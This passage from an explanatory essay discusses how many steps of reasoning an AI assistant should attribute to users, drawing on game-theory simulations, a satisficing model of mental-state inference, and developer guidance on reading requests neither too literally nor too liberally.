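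This seems to conflict with the results of Mu and colleagues, whose agents failed when they were two orders apart. The results probably differ because Mu's fixed agents assumed their partner had one particular depth and never revised that assumption, while Devaine's deeper players allowed for several depths and learned which was right. This suggests that a gap in depth does little harm to a cooperating pair as long as the deeper partner tries to learn the other's depth. However, Devaine's players had 512 rounds to do so and knew the payoffs from the start. An assistant has less time and must also work out what the user wants.

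Mistakes in reasoning are another reason to stop early. In *Evolution of a theory of mind*, Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024) simulated a population playing the Centipede Game. Two players alternate, and on each turn a player can take the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or pass, which makes the pot grow. A perfectly rational player who expects the other player to be perfectly rational too takes the money at once, but when people play, most games end between a third and two thirds of the way through.

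The simulated players took between zero and four steps of reasoning. At each step, a player could slip and reach a conclusion that was one move too early or too late. The more likely slips were, the more evolution favoured players who took fewer steps. The simulation matched real games best when the chance of a slip was 19 per cent per step. At that rate, a player completes one step without a slip 81 per cent of the time, two steps 66 per cent, and four steps 43 per cent.

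An assistant would make different errors, such as guessing wrongly what a user has noticed or what she thinks the assistant knows, but they would add up in the same way. If it gets each guess right 90 per cent of the time, all four guesses in a chain will be right only 66 per cent of the time. It may do better to stop after one guess and watch what happens.

Lenaerts and colleagues also describe earlier work by Stahl, who concluded that a shallow player who happens to choose the right action does as well as one who reasoned her way there. Shallow reasoning is probably enough for most requests to an assistant, too. If a user asks for the capital of Mongolia, a literal reading and a deep one lead to the same answer.

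### The cost of computing it

Deeper reasoning also takes more computation, and how fast the cost grows depends on what the assistant considers at each step. Suppose it has to simulate a decision for every person it imagines, including the people whom those people imagine. Without reusing any results, it needs this many simulated decisions, counting its own:

| Level of the assistant | One type of person at each step | All lower levels at each step | One type of person with five possible aims |
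|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 31 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 156 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 781 |

Simulating a single chain of reasoning takes little computation. If the assistant also allows for every lower level, the work doubles with each added level, and allowing for five possible aims multiplies it by about five. Many of these simulated decisions are the same, so the assistant can avoid much of this work by storing and reusing results. Reusing results is harder when people know different things, because a user's beliefs about her manager may differ from the assistant's.

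Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, tested a way to avoid most of this work. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on something good enough. They collected 687 routes people took through mazes. Some people could see the whole maze and their exit. Others didn't know which exit was theirs, or couldn't see the layout in advance. A full model covered every combination of what a person might want and believe. Three simpler models were each built on a single assumption about what the person knew.

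Pöppel and Kopp's system starts with the simplest model and keeps a running total of surprise. Each move adds −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to that move. With natural logarithms, a move assigned a probability of 90 per cent adds 0.1, and one assigned 5 per cent adds 3. When the total passes a threshold, the system switches to whichever of the simple models best explains the whole route so far. It also raises the threshold by half, so that it doesn't keep switching.

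This took 2.6 milliseconds on average, against 33 for the full model, and it also predicted people's moves better. Lower scores are better here:

| What people knew | Switching system | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13.1 | 29.1 |
| The layout, but not which exit was theirs | 48.8 | 48.9 |
| The exit, but not the layout | 40.9 | 53.1 |

The scores varied widely from route to route, but the switching system did at least as well as the full model on 85 per cent of routes. The difference was largest for people who knew everything. The full model kept allowing for false beliefs these people didn't have, so it could never predict their next move with much confidence.

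The simple models differed in what they assumed about a person's knowledge, and none involved reasoning about another mind. Still, an assistant could apply the same rule to depth. It would start by reading the user literally and consider deeper explanations only when her behaviour became hard to explain. People who are just giving an instruction rarely state the same limit three times, so her repeated "2025 only" would count as one oddity, and a second might be enough to make the assistant reconsider its reading.

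The rule misses planned behaviour that looks ordinary. Someone might skip a cat video to avoid being shown many more of them, but people skip videos all the time, so an assistant that waited for surprising behaviour would keep taking her at face value. To catch such cases, it would have to test its literal reading now and then, for instance by offering her another cat video and seeing what she does.

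### What developers tell their models

AI companies have published guidance on the related question of how far an assistant should go beyond the words of a request. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, asks Claude to interpret what people want "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so a single word could be too literal an answer. If a user asked an assistant to correct her spelling and it rewrote her argument, that would be too liberal.

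OpenAI revised its guidance, the Model Spec, in October 2026, and explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage on the two errors. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases nobody foresaw, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own. In OpenAI's example of an angry email, the model can point out that the user may regret sending it, but shouldn't treat that prediction as a decision she has already made.

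The two companies see much the same pair of dangers, but OpenAI says more about how the model should handle them. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should cover several readings of an ambiguous request if it can, check with the user when she might not stand by the request on reflection, and ask for clarification as needed. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also added a subsection on using earlier conversations and memories to understand what people intend. According to Mowshowitz, the model should adjust to this history without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request. This caution fits the evidence that a person's depth in one setting is a poor guide to her depth in another.

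Each company's distinction differs somewhat from depth of reasoning. A user who asks for "a word that means happy" and hopes for five hasn't thought about how the assistant will interpret her. She is a literal human who left something out, which the assistant can infer from what people usually want. The assistant could also take a user too literally when she has chosen her words with great care. Advice to avoid both extremes therefore doesn't establish how many steps of reasoning an assistant should expect from a user.

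Mowshowitz argues that many of the new examples in the Model Spec teach little about difficult cases because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Researchers would have to test how those models treat a user who repeats herself.

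The advice to cover several readings does suit that user. The assistant can rename the files in the 2025 folder and add one line saying that it changed nothing in the 2024 folder. It doesn't have to decide whether she repeated herself out of habit or because she was worried about the 2024 folder, since the line takes only a second to read and gives her the answer she wanted if she was worried.
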